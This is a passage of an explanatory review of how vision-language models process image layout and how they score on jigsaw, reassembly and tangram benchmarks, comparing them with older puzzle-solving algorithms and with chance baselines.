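# Can large vision-language models reason about spatial layout? Evidence from puzzle and reassembly tests

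## How vision-language models read images and what reassembly asks of them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen-VL models. People use them to describe photographs, read receipts and operate software from screenshots. Much of that work depends on spatial layout, meaning where things sit in a picture relative to one another. Layout has long been a weak point, and developers still warn customers about it. In documentation from October 2026, OpenAI says its models struggle to locate things precisely and gives chess positions as an example. Anthropic's *Vision* guide, as of November 2026, describes the coordinates that Claude returns as approximate.

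Reassembly tasks test this directly by asking a model to arrange shuffled parts of a whole correctly. The best-known example is a photograph cut into a grid of squares. A researcher can make such puzzles from any photograph, without paying anyone to label it, and always has the exact answer. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found several models near chance on puzzles of just four pieces. By 2026 results had become more uneven. *JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on puzzles of 16 interlocking pieces. One model placed most of the pieces correctly, and the other four stayed close to chance.

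A program that can name every animal in a photograph might still fail to put the photograph's four quarters back together. Part of the reason may be how the program first processes the image.

### From pixels to an answer

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, ran the open model InternVL3 on images of 448 × 448 pixels, so its numbers can serve as the example.

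The vision encoder turns an image into long lists of numbers, called vectors, that the language part of the model can use. It first divides the photograph into 32 rows of 32 square patches, 1,024 in total, each 14 pixels wide. It then converts the colour values of each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of processing blocks. In every block, an operation called attention mixes information between patches, so by the end the vector for a patch of feathers can also reflect the bird around it.

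The model then condenses the 1,024 vectors into 256 visual tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen models do this with a small network, the merger, which combines each 2×2 group of neighbouring vectors into one. In the example, each token represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic gives the same size for Claude, so an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels becomes 1,296 tokens. Recent OpenAI models use squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens.

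Attention by itself ignores where a patch came from, so the encoder needs an added position code. InternVL3 stores one learned vector for each cell of the 32×32 grid and adds it to the patch in that cell once, before the first block. Qwen2.5-VL uses a rotary code in every block, which rotates each patch's vectors by angles proportional to its row and column before attention compares them. The comparison between two patches then depends on how many rows and columns separate them. Qwen3-VL uses both methods.

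Next, the visual tokens enter the language part, a large language model like those behind text chatbots. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL inserts the image vectors into the model's context like the vectors for any word. This turns the grid into a sequence, in which a square directly below another in the 448-pixel photograph comes 16 places later. InternVL3 numbers its tokens consecutively, so the language part has to work out from these gaps which squares were vertical neighbours, or rely on what the encoder already put into the vectors. Qwen2.5-VL instead gives each visual token separate numbers for time, height and width.

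Finally, the language model generates its answer one token at a time, using the image tokens, the question and the tokens it has already generated.

Cui and colleagues identify three ways that information about a direction such as "left" can reach the answer: through the encoder's position code, through the numbering and order of tokens in the language part, and through the content of the patches. For example, a face in profile shows which way it points without any position code. Cui and colleagues' experiments indicate that the encoder's code matters most for left and right in the models they tested.

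### Where layout can drop out

Several steps in this chain can weaken layout information, though none discards it entirely. Some detail may be lost before the image reaches the encoder, because commercial services shrink large images to fit a size limit. Li and colleagues' sheet of 144 puzzle pieces measures 2412 by 2432 pixels, or 5,776 of OpenAI's patches. GPT-5.4-mini accepts at most 2,500 by default, so each piece gets about 17 patches instead of 40.

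Researchers more often blame the encoder's training. Many encoders began with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match each picture with its own caption rather than with other captions. The caption "a dog and a ball on the grass" fits equally well whichever side the ball is on, so this training gives the encoder little incentive to record the side. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that encoders of this type favour overall meaning over local structure, and that spatial information degrades further when training aligns the encoder with the language part. In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) also blame the flattening of the image into a line. They changed both in LLaVA, an open research model, which affected spatial performance but did not fully fix the weakness.

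The remaining possibility is that the language component receives the layout intact but uses it poorly. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish failures in encoding the image, combining visual with verbal information, and reasoning in language. If the model's internal signal for an object's position is wrong, and its wrong answer matches that signal, the reasoning stage is probably not to blame. Altering the pixels can then help show whether the fault lies in encoding the image or in combining visual with verbal information.

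Developers have tried to address these problems. The Qwen team rewrote its training captions to include spatial layout. Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language part, to keep fine visual detail that the final level may lose.

In a jigsaw test, the position code gives each piece's location on the shuffled sheet, which the model needs to tell the pieces apart. To work out where a piece belongs, the model has to use its content, either what the piece shows (sky usually goes above sea) or how its edges continue into another piece. The edge evidence is a strip one pixel wide, inside a token that summarises 784 pixels. Tokens also don't always line up with the edges of the pieces. If a 448-pixel photograph is cut into a 2×2 puzzle, each piece fills exactly 8 by 8 tokens. In a 3×3 puzzle, the seams run through the middle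 of tokens, so one vector blends pixels from two pieces that may not belong together.

### Arrangements, scores and chance

Formally, solving a jigsaw means finding a permutation, an ordering that uses every piece exactly once. Zeng and colleagues cut an image into an m×m grid, shuffle the pieces and number them from top left to bottom right. The solution is the ordering of those numbers that restores the picture.

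There are two easily confused ways to write down an ordering. If the restored 2×2 picture has pieces 2 and 3 on top and pieces 1 and 4 below, listing the piece in each slot gives 2, 3, 1, 4, while listing the slot for each piece gives 3, 1, 2, 4. Zeng and colleagues write the arrangement slot by slot, while Li and colleagues ask for a row and column for each piece. The two lists differ for 14 of the 24 possible 2×2 arrangements, and a model that solved such a puzzle but wrote the wrong kind of list would fail it.

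Researchers mostly use three scores. Exact match is the share of puzzles in which every piece is correct. Piece accuracy is the share of pieces in their correct positions. Adjacency accuracy is the share of neighbouring pairs in the correct arrangement that are also neighbours in the answer. Each has a chance level, the score to expect from random answers. Four pieces allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements, so a random guess has a 4.2% chance of an exact match. Each piece has a one in four chance of landing in its correct position, so the chance level for piece accuracy is 25%. For adjacency, Li and colleagues derive a chance level of 4/[N(N+1)] on an N×N grid, counting two pieces as neighbours whichever side of each other they are on. If the direction must also be correct, the chance level is a quarter of that.

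| Grid | Arrangements | Exact match | Piece accuracy | Adjacency, direction ignored | Adjacency, direction counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 24 | 4.2% | 25% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 3×3 | 362,880 | 0.0003% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 4×4 | about 2 × 10^13 | almost 0 | 6.25% | 20% | 5% |
| 8×8 | about 10^89 | almost 0 | 1.6% | 5.6% | 1.4% |

Zeng and colleagues also measured random answers. As the arithmetic predicts, these scored 4.1% exact match and 24.9% piece accuracy on 2×2 puzzles, and 0.0% and 11.2% on 3×3 puzzles.

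The same answer can score 0% or 100% depending on the metric. If the correct grid, read row by row, is 1 2 / 3 4 and the answer is 2 1 / 4 3, piece accuracy is 0% because every piece is in the wrong place. Adjacency accuracy is 100% if direction is ignored, because all four pairs of neighbours (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4) still touch. If direction counts, adjacency accuracy is 50%, because the vertical pairs are right but the horizontal pairs are reversed. A model that can tell which pieces belong next to each other, but can't tell left from right, would produce this mirrored arrangement.

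The direction-free score is nearly useless on a 2×2 grid because, of the 24 ways to place all four pieces, eight earn 100% and the other sixteen earn 50%.

Chance levels also depend on how the puzzles are shuffled. Zeng and colleagues built their training puzzles so that every piece starts in the wrong place. Only 9 of the 24 arrangements qualify, and guessing among those 9 succeeds 11% of the time. Their test puzzles start with anywhere from no pieces to all but two in place, and a model can score well on the easier ones without moving a piece. If it returns a 3×3 puzzle unchanged when seven of the nine pieces start in place, its piece accuracy is 78%.

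### How older programs solve jigsaws

Computer programs solved picture puzzles long before vision-language models existed. *Benchmarking Content-Based Puzzle Solvers on Corrupted Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) describes most of these programs as having two components, a measure of how well the borders of two pieces match and a strategy that uses this measure to place the pieces.

The simplest measure takes the pixels along two touching borders, subtracts their colour values pair by pair, squares the differences and adds them up. Say the right border of piece A has three grey pixels with brightness 10, 50 and 90. Piece B has 12, 48 and 91 on its left border, so the differences are 2, 2 and 1 and the total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Piece C has 15, 40 and 100, for a total of 25 + 100 + 100 = 225. Piece D has 60, 55 and 20, for a total of 7,425. B has the lowest total, so the program puts it to the right of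 A.

Pomeranz, Shemesh and Ben-Shahar (2011), in *A fully automated greedy square jigsaw puzzle solver*, also checked matches in the other direction. Two pieces are "best buddies" if each is the other's best match on the sides being joined. Their program starts from one piece and places best buddies around it. When there are none left or several to choose from, it uses the best available match. It then finds regions in which all neighbours are best buddies, rebuilds from the largest, and repeats this until the share of best buddies stops rising.

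They also found that squaring the pixel differences is a poor choice. When a sharp edge in a photograph runs along a cut, the true neighbours differ strongly at a few pixels. A single difference of 100 adds 10,000 to the total when squared, but about 4 when raised to the power 0.3. With 0.3 as the power, the true neighbour was the best match 86% of the time on puzzles of 432 pieces, up from 79%.

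On those puzzles the full program put 94% of pieces in their correct positions and restored 65% of the images perfectly, taking a little over a minute per puzzle. It also solved one puzzle of 3,300 pieces without a mistake. *A Genetic Algorithm-Based Solver for Very Large Jigsaw Puzzles* (Sholomon, David and Netanyahu, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes a program for larger puzzles, which starts with 1,000 random arrangements and repeatedly combines well-fitting regions from pairs of them. On images of 22,834 pieces, it got about 96% of neighbours right, including their direction, after about 13 hours on an ordinary computer. More recent solvers handle tens of thousands of pieces, according to *Solving Convex Partition Visual Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025).

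So the task is fairly easy for computers, at least when the pieces are clean, upright squares from a natural photograph. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly, but photographs are easier because the borders of the pieces carry so much information. Comparisons with vision-language models need some care, though. The older programs received exact pixel values for each piece, whereas Claude or Qwen2.5-VL condenses an area the size of their standard piece, 28 by 28 pixels, into a single visual token. The older programs also don't need to recognize what a picture shows, so a high score proves that the pixels contained the necessary information but is little evidence of spatial reasoning.

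Border matching can also go wrong. In one of Pomeranz and colleagues' results, on 2,360 pieces, 95% of neighbours were right but only 0.21% of pieces were in their correct positions, because the assembled picture had shifted. Sholomon and colleagues even found arrangements whose borders matched better than those of the original photograph. The correct answer to a jigsaw is the arrangement of the pieces before the picture was cut, and the pixels do not always determine it.

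### Recognising a relation and rebuilding a layout

Most tests of spatial ability in vision-language models cover relations that the picture already shows, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. Li and colleagues call this recognition and contrast it with reconstruction, in which the solver has to infer the relations from fragments and make them all fit together. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test on everyday scenes, found that models handled simple two-object relations reliably but failed when they had to combine several cues. Large proprietary models and small open ones often made the same errors.

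Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. A 3×3 puzzle has 12 pairs of neighbours. If a model judged each pair correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 12 right in 28% of puzzles. On a 4×4 grid, which has 24 pairs, it would get them all right in only 8%. These figures are a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a careful solver can use one relation to correct another. Still, a steep fall in accuracy with puzzle size does not by itself prove a special inability to handle large layouts.

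The answer format also makes the task harder. A person tries a piece, looks, and moves it. A model that answers in text writes a list of numbers and gets no picture of the arrangement it has proposed unless a program draws it. Zeng and colleagues supplied such a program, with commands to swap two pieces and view the result. Three swaps are enough to solve any 2×2 puzzle.

### Six candidate explanations

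Researchers have proposed several reasons for the failures, and each predicts something different.

1. The encoder loses layout, in which case a probe (a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal numbers) should fail to recover positions from the visual tokens, and a better encoder should help more than a larger language part.
2. The language part does not use the layout it receives, so probes should find the correct position even where the model's own answer is wrong.
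3. Training data seldom describes layout, which predicts better scores from captions that spell it out, with no change to the architecture.
4. The model cannot track many constraints at once, so it should judge single pairs of pieces well and fail as their number grows, even when every piece stays large and clear.
5. The model has had no practice, and a modest amount of training on puzzles should then produce a large gain that carries over to new images.
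6. The test misleads, through interchangeable pieces of blank sky or a confusing answer format, and scores should rise once the testers remove those flaws.

These explanations can all be partly true, and some of their predictions overlap. A jump in scores after puzzle training fits a lack of practice, but the training could also have taught the language part to use position information it had not been using, or a shortcut that works only for that kind of puzzle. Results on larger grids and different tasks help distinguish between these explanations more than the jump itself does.

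The explanations also predict different effects of model size. Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter version and its 235-billion-parameter flagship use the same type of encoder, with about 400 million parameters, so almost all of the difference is in the language part, which is about 30 times larger in the flagship. The larger language part should help if the problem is keeping track of many pieces, but not if the layout is already missing from the visual tokens.

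## Jigsaw tests of models with no puzzle training

The most direct way to test reassembly is to give a model a zero-shot puzzle, meaning that researchers have not trained it on the task and include no worked examples in the prompt. Zero-shot jigsaw scores from 2025 and 2026 range from below chance to 100%. Newer models account for some of that range, but even a single model can do very poorly on one test and fairly well on another, depending on how researchers present the pieces and what kind of answer they ask for.

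### Two pieces

In *Jigsaw-R1* (May 2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues cut 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection, into two, three or four pieces each and gave the model each shuffled picture as a single image. A "full" question asked where every piece belonged. A "pair" question asked how two of the pieces lay relative to each other in the original, with two options if the puzzle was a single row or column and eight if it was a 2×2 grid.

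Guessing would score 50% on pair questions about two-piece puzzles. When told to reason first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 54.1%, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 61.9%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 61.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 43.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models without puzzle training do no better than random guessing. That is slightly too harsh, because guessing on 1,000 questions would rarely give a score more than about three points from 50%, but the scores are still very low for such a small puzzle.

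With only two pieces, a full question asks for the same fact as a pair question, but the scores differed. GPT-4.1 got 79.0% of the full questions right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 91.7% when told to answer directly, against 52.5% on pair questions under the same instruction. The wording of the pair questions may be part of the reason. A pair question identifies the pieces by where they are now and asks where they used to be, so a correct answer might be "2 is directly to the left of 1" even though piece 2 is currently on the right.

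A model could also score well on the two-piece puzzles without looking at the picture, by always answering "swap", if most of the puzzles were presented with their pieces swapped. The 50% chance level assumes that only half were. The results for three pieces in a row don't rule this out. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged each of the three pairs correctly 92% of the time, independently, it would order the whole row correctly about 77% of the time. It scored 26.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

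On 2×2 puzzles every model was close to the 4.2% chance level for exact match. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best with 8.0%, and GPT-4.1 reached 7.3%.

Some of the lowest scores reflect the answer format. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0% on every full puzzle when told to answer directly, because it did not write its answers as a grid. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, got 16% to 21% on two-piece full puzzles, where random valid answers should be right about half the time.

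Wang and colleagues left the strongest models of the time out of the main test. In a few informal trials, OpenAI's o3, using image tools in ChatGPT, solved 2×2 puzzles well but had trouble with 3×3 puzzles.

### Choosing an order and writing one out

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-Puzzles*, built a broader test from 1,100 photographs. Two people chose these from about 10,000 candidates, rejecting blurry pictures and any that allowed more than one sensible arrangement. The five tasks range from choosing the piece that fills a gap, which the researchers consider easiest, to choosing the correct order of four shuffled quarters, which they consider hardest. Of the 24 models they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 77.14% overall.

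Three people did the same tasks on a subset of 220 photographs and averaged 96.36%. On this subset, Lyu and colleagues added a sixth task, which asked the model to write out the order of the quarters without any options to choose from. The table gives the percentage scores on the subset.

| Task | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing piece, random alternatives | 25 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
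| Choose the missing piece, similar alternatives | 25 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Match a piece to one of two gaps | 50 | 77.7 | 95.5 |
| Match a piece to one of four gaps | 25 | 56.8 | 91.4 |
| Say how two quarters were related | 33 | 57.3 | 93.2 |
| Find a rotated or mirrored quarter | 28 | 71.4 | 97.3 |
| Choose the order of four quarters | 25 | 70.9 | 97.7 |
| Write the order of four quarters | 4.2 | 30.0 | 94.1 |

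Gemini almost always identified which piece belonged to the picture but was much less reliable at identifying where a piece went. *PuzzleMate* (2026), which later tested models as puzzle assistants, similarly found that they answered questions about local details far better than they put several pieces in order.

In one test, the model sees only two quarters of a photograph and has to say whether they were side by side, one above the other, or not adjacent. Gemini got 57.3% and people got 93.2%, so the quarters usually contain enough information. Gemini's difficulty with just two pieces is some evidence against the idea that models fail mainly because they cannot track many constraints at once.

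Lyu and colleagues emphasize the drop from 70.9% to 30.0% when the options are removed, which they take as a sign that models struggle to build a chain of spatial reasoning on their own. They found that Gemini sometimes reached an order that was not among the options, then rechecked and corrected its answer. It could not catch errors this way without the options.

Much of the drop could have a simpler explanation. A model might know only which quarter belongs in the top left. The three wrong options are random orders, so it can rule out most of them because they put a different quarter there. If it guesses among the remaining options, it will be right 71% of the time. If the same model has to write out the order, it must guess the other three positions and will be right one time in six. A model that knew the full order in 18% of puzzles, and one quarter's position in about 85% of the rest,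 would match both of Gemini's scores. The two tasks may therefore measure the same partial knowledge, and the written one is the better measure of whether a model can rebuild the picture.

### One model, very different scores

Before training their own model, Zeng and colleagues tested several models with no puzzle training on 300 images, including street scenes, detailed high-resolution photographs and pictures containing text. On 2×2 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an exact-match score of 46.4%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 41.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 27.4%, compared with 4.1% for random answers. The paper's abstract says existing models perform "near randomly" on simple jigsaws. That is true of the 8-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, which scored 4.1% and 3.5%, but not of Gemini, which solved about eleven times as many puzzles as random guessing.

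Average scores on 3×3 puzzles, taken over eight levels of difficulty, fell to 14.6% for Gemini, 4.9% for GPT-4o and 3.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Gemini solved 7.0% of the puzzles that started with no piece in place and 32.0% of those that started with seven pieces in place, which can be solved with one swap.

Piece accuracy overstates performance on these 3×3 puzzles because it counts pieces that started in the right place. Gemini averaged 45.1%, about four times chance, but a program that returned every puzzle unchanged would average 38.9%. When seven pieces were already in place, leaving the puzzle unchanged would score 78%, but Gemini scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 64.0%. Both models must often have moved pieces that were already correct.

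The next table gives exact-match scores, in percent, on 2×2 puzzles in the three studies. The first column of scores is from Wang and colleagues, the second from Zeng and colleagues, and the third from Lyu and colleagues' full set of 1,100 photographs. A range in the first column means the two prompts gave different results.

| Model | Writes the order, pieces in one image | Writes the order, 300 mixed images | Picks one of four orders |
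|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.2 | 4.1 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 46.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.6–8.0 | 27.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5–4.2 | 9.5 | 28.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | not tested | 3.5 | 57.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored at least three times as high in Zeng and colleagues' test as in Wang and colleagues'. The answer format may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues ask for the slot of each piece, and Zeng and colleagues ask for the piece in each slot, but the two lists are identical for 10 of the 24 arrangements. If Qwen had solved 27.4% of Wang and colleagues' puzzles and written the wrong kind of list every time, it would still have scored about 11%, which is higher than its actual score.

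The prompts differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues' prompt is a few lines long and comes with one composite image. Zeng and colleagues' published prompt supplies the four pieces as separate images labelled A to D, so no visual token can blend pixels from two pieces. It includes advice to look for text or edges that continue across a join. Besides the commands for swapping and viewing, it has commands for cropping and enlarging parts of the picture. Zeng and colleagues used this prompt to collect examples and to train their model, but do not say whether the untrained models had the same commands during the test. If they did, the comparison is between models with feedback and models without.

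GPT-4o wrote out the whole order correctly in 41.1% of puzzles in Zeng and colleagues' test. In Lyu and colleagues' test, which also supplies the quarters as separate images, it picked the right one of four orders only 31.6% of the time, though this should be much easier. The photographs are unlikely to explain the low score, since Lyu and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones. But they also told models to give only the answer. Separate images are therefore not enough, and letting the model reason before answering, perhaps together with the commands, probably made more difference. Turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode also raised its score on Lyu and colleagues' ordering task from 34.5% to 64.8%.

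InternVL3-78B showed the opposite pattern, ranking third of the 24 models at picking the right order but scoring at chance in Zeng and colleagues' test. A model that could not make out the layout at all would not pick the right order 57% of the time, so its trouble in Zeng and colleagues' test was more likely with handling the long prompt or producing the required answer. They noticed a similar problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which followed the instructions poorly and wrote faulty code.

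All this supports the view that tests can understate models' abilities. But the strongest model here still failed on more than half of its four-piece puzzles, even under the conditions that suited it best.

### Sixteen pieces and more

JigShape, the July 2026 test by Li and colleagues, uses pieces with tabs and blanks, like those of a shop-bought jigsaw, partly because plain rectangles of sky or grass can be interchangeable. The puzzles have between 16 and 256 pieces. The model sees a sheet of numbered pieces, all the right way up. The prompt tells it to find the corner pieces, which have two flat edges, then the other border pieces, which have one, and to match the rest by picture and shape. The model must answer with only a row and column for each piece, although GPT-5.5 and one version of xAI's Grok 4.2 reasoned internally first.

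Each model attempted 250 puzzles of each size up to 12×12. Li and colleagues did not test models without puzzle training on the largest puzzles, because all of these models were already at chance on 144 pieces. The table gives piece accuracy in percent. The last row is a calculation, explained below, rather than a model's result.

| Model | 4×4 | 8×8 | 12×12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.65 | 4.37 | 0.67 |
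| Grok 4.2, reasoning | 11.97 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.50 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.2, no reasoning | 6.90 | 1.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.75 | 1.57 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.62 | 1.57 | 0.69 |
| Random guessing | 6.25 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Flat edges only | 56.25 | 14.06 | 6.25 |

GPT-5.5 also solved 26.4% of the 4×4 puzzles completely, and no other model solved any. Grok and Claude did slightly better than chance, although Li and colleagues describe every model except GPT-5.5 as no better than chance. Random guessing over 250 puzzles would rarely score more than a percentage point above or below 6.25%, so luck doesn't explain Grok's 11.97% or Claude's 8.50%. But Grok's advantage amounts to only about one extra correct piece per puzzle, and Claude's to a third of a piece.

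Random guessing is also a very weak baseline for this test. Because the pieces are upright, a piece with flat edges at the top and left can only be the top left corner. A solver that used only the flat edges could place all four corners, send every other border piece to the correct side, and put the rest in the middle. If it guessed within each of those nine groups, it would get one piece per group right on average, or nine pieces on a grid of any size, which is 56% of a 16-piece puzzle.

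GPT-5.5's 69.65% is less impressive next to that figure. Its complete solutions are better evidence of skill, because a solver using only flat edges would complete just one 4×4 puzzle in 384. In GPT-5.5's answers, 71% of the joins had a tab facing a blank, compared with 31% by chance, so the model was making some use of the pieces' shapes.

The other models apparently could not use even the flat edges, since placing just the four corners would have given them 25%. Spotting a straight edge does not require searching through arrangements or remembering many constraints, so an overload of constraints is a poor explanation for these failures. Either the models did not perceive the edges properly or they did not turn what they perceived into positions.

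Li and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 on 4×4 puzzles with straight cuts instead of tabs. Its piece accuracy dropped to 23.9% and its exact-match rate to 0.4%. They conclude that most of its success came from the shapes of the tabs and blanks, and some from the picture, since 23.9% is still nearly four times chance.

The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about tabs and blanks. Straight cuts also make every piece a rectangle, so flat outer edges no longer distinguish border pieces from middle ones. Knowing which edges are flat adds 50 points over random guessing, more than the 46 points GPT-5.5 lost. Straight cuts also remove the bit of the neighbouring square's picture that each tab carries. A version with straight cuts that still let a solver recognise the border would help separate these effects.

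### Whether small errors add up

Occasional independent slips could in principle account for the whole fall on larger grids, and GPT-5.5's scores make it possible to check.

If the model placed each piece correctly 69.65% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 0.3% of the 4×4 puzzles (0.6965¹⁶). It actually completed 26.4%, nearly 90 times as many. With independent errors, it would need to place each piece correctly 92% of the time to reach that figure.

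The model solved 66 of the 250 puzzles perfectly and placed an average of 59% of the pieces correctly in the rest, so its successes were concentrated in some of the puzzles. The task itself causes some clustering, because a misplaced piece takes another piece's slot, and once 15 pieces are right, only one slot is left for the last. That alone seems unlikely to produce so large a gap, so some photographs were probably much easier for the model than others.

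Independent errors on individual pieces don't explain the 8×8 results either. At the same error rate per piece, GPT-5.5 would complete almost none of these puzzles but still place about 70% of the pieces correctly. It placed only 4.37% correctly, an average of 2.8 pieces out of 64, which is fewer than the four corners it was told to find first.

GPT-5.5's adjacency accuracy was only 10.6%, against 5.6% by chance, so its low score is not explained by a well-assembled picture that had shifted to one side, as can happen with the older solvers.

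Loss of detail is not an obvious cause either. JigShape's sheets grow with the number of pieces, and each piece gets a square about 180 pixels wide on the 4×4 sheet and 190 on the 8×8 sheet. If GPT-5.5 divides images into 32-pixel squares, as other recent OpenAI models do, and receives both sheets at full size, each piece gets about 35 visual tokens on the 4×4 sheet and 37 on the 8×8 sheet. However, each piece on the 8×8 sheet shows a quarter as much of the scene, so it is harder to recognise.

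The other big change is the number of pieces. Li and colleagues tried to make an 8×8 puzzle easier for GPT-5.5 by filling in part of the solution. With the 28 border pieces in place, it got 3.8% of the remaining 36 right, compared with 2.8% for guessing. With 60 pieces in place, it put the last four in the correct 2×2 area but mixed up their positions. The paper's text reports 25% accuracy on these four, the same as guessing, but its table reports 2.5%. On either figure, GPT-5.5 showed no sign of being able to finish the puzzle.

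This is evidence against the idea that the model fails because it has to search for the right arrangement, since four pieces allow only 24 arrangements and GPT-5.5 could solve some puzzles with 16 pieces. The difficulty may instead be the crowded sheet, if the model can't reliably pick out the right few pieces among 64 and compare their edges.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are no longer the latest. In January 2026, the online hobby project *Benchmark Results* reported that GPT-5.2 solved 95% of 3×3 puzzles, though it worked by successive swaps and could see the finished picture. The newest scores come from *AdaLoop* (2026), published in October, which includes a jigsaw completion task. The task has a set of standard puzzles, labelled in-distribution, and a set that departs from these, labelled out-of-distribution. The scores are in percent.

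| Model | Standard puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures don't show how the same models would do on JigShape, because completing a jigsaw may not require a model to rearrange a whole picture. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published JigShape scores for these models. The figures do rule out any general claim that leading models fail at jigsaws. Models released in the same year can score far apart, and even the best two lose a good deal of accuracy when the puzzles change.

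## Tangrams, picture sequences, furniture and broken artefacts

Low jigsaw scores could come from features specific to jigsaws, such as thin strips of edge that the encoder blurs, or sheets crowded with numbered pieces. Other assembly tasks leave out some of these features. Tangram pieces carry no picture, comic panels have no edges to join, and worn fragments have lost their original edges. Furniture and rooms add a third dimension. Models do badly on several of these tasks, but their scores on photographs of furniture and apartments rose quickly in 2026.

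### Tangrams

A tangram is a set of seven flat pieces: five triangles in three sizes, a square and a parallelogram. The player moves, turns and sometimes flips them to fill an outline with no gaps or overlaps. The pieces have no picture on them, so the player must rely on geometry alone.

*TangramPuzzle* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) has two tasks for each of 668 tangrams. In the outline task, the model receives the corner coordinates of all seven assembled pieces as text and picks the shape they form from four silhouettes. In the construction task, it receives the outline, both as text and as a picture marked with coordinates, and must give the position of every corner of every piece.

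Many outlines have more than one solution, so a program checks each construction against the rules rather than a single answer. Every piece must keep its size and shape, no two pieces may overlap, and together they must form one connected figure. The program also measures how well the answer covers the outline, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. If the outline has an area of 100 and the answer covers 90 of it but also extends 10 beyond it, the IoU is 90/110, or 82%.

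The table gives the results in percent, for models released in 2025.

| Model | Picks the right outline | IoU of construction | Constructions with misshapen pieces | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7 | 85.9 | 37.6 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1 | 50.6 | 83.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 29.2 | 36.2 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
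| Random guessing | 25.0 | – | – | – |
| People | 100.0 | – | – | 72.7 |

The outline task is probably easier than it looks. The three wrong silhouettes come from other tangrams chosen at random, so a model could often find the right one by comparing overall width and height.

Construction is hard for people too. The three experts whom Liu and colleagues tested solved 46%, 72% and 100% of their puzzles. When they failed, they usually left the puzzle unfinished and seldom broke the rules. The models, by contrast, nearly always gave an answer, and often roughly matched the outline by using misshapen or overlapping pieces. On one U-shaped target, Claude stretched the pieces, InternVL3 overlapped them, and GPT-5.2 drew a plausible outline from the wrong set of pieces. If scored only on the area covered, Claude would have received 62% for puzzles it never solved.

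The share of answers with misshapen pieces exaggerates the problem a little, because an answer counts even if only one of its seven pieces is misshapen. If each piece had an independent 28% chance of being the wrong shape, 90% of answers would contain at least one. A 28% error rate would still be high for keeping a single triangle the same size.

Almost all of Gemini 3 Pro's failures came from breaking the rules. It produced a legal arrangement in 22.6% of puzzles and solved 21.6%, so nearly every legal arrangement also filled the outline.

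Liu and colleagues tested whether the models were failing because coordinates are awkward to write. In a simplified version, the model gives only an angle, a shift and an optional flip for each piece, and a program works out the corners, so pieces can't be stretched. Gemini's success rate fell to 3.6% and its IoU to 37%, and they conclude that the original format did not cause the failures. However, the simplified version is also harder in one respect, because the model has to calculate where each corner will land, whereas in the full version it can copy corners of the outline straight into its answer. Both versions require arithmetic as well as spatial reasoning.

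The picture did help Gemini. It solved 12.3% of the puzzles from the text alone. With the picture but no text description of the outline, it solved 22.8%, about the same as with both. Gemini must therefore have been getting usable layout information from the image, although the coordinates printed on it made this easier.

Zong and Tan (2026), in *TangramSR*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and three open models on a much simpler task, placing one or two pieces. Each model saw a silhouette and estimated a piece's position, angle and size, either all together or one at a time with the other two set to their true values.

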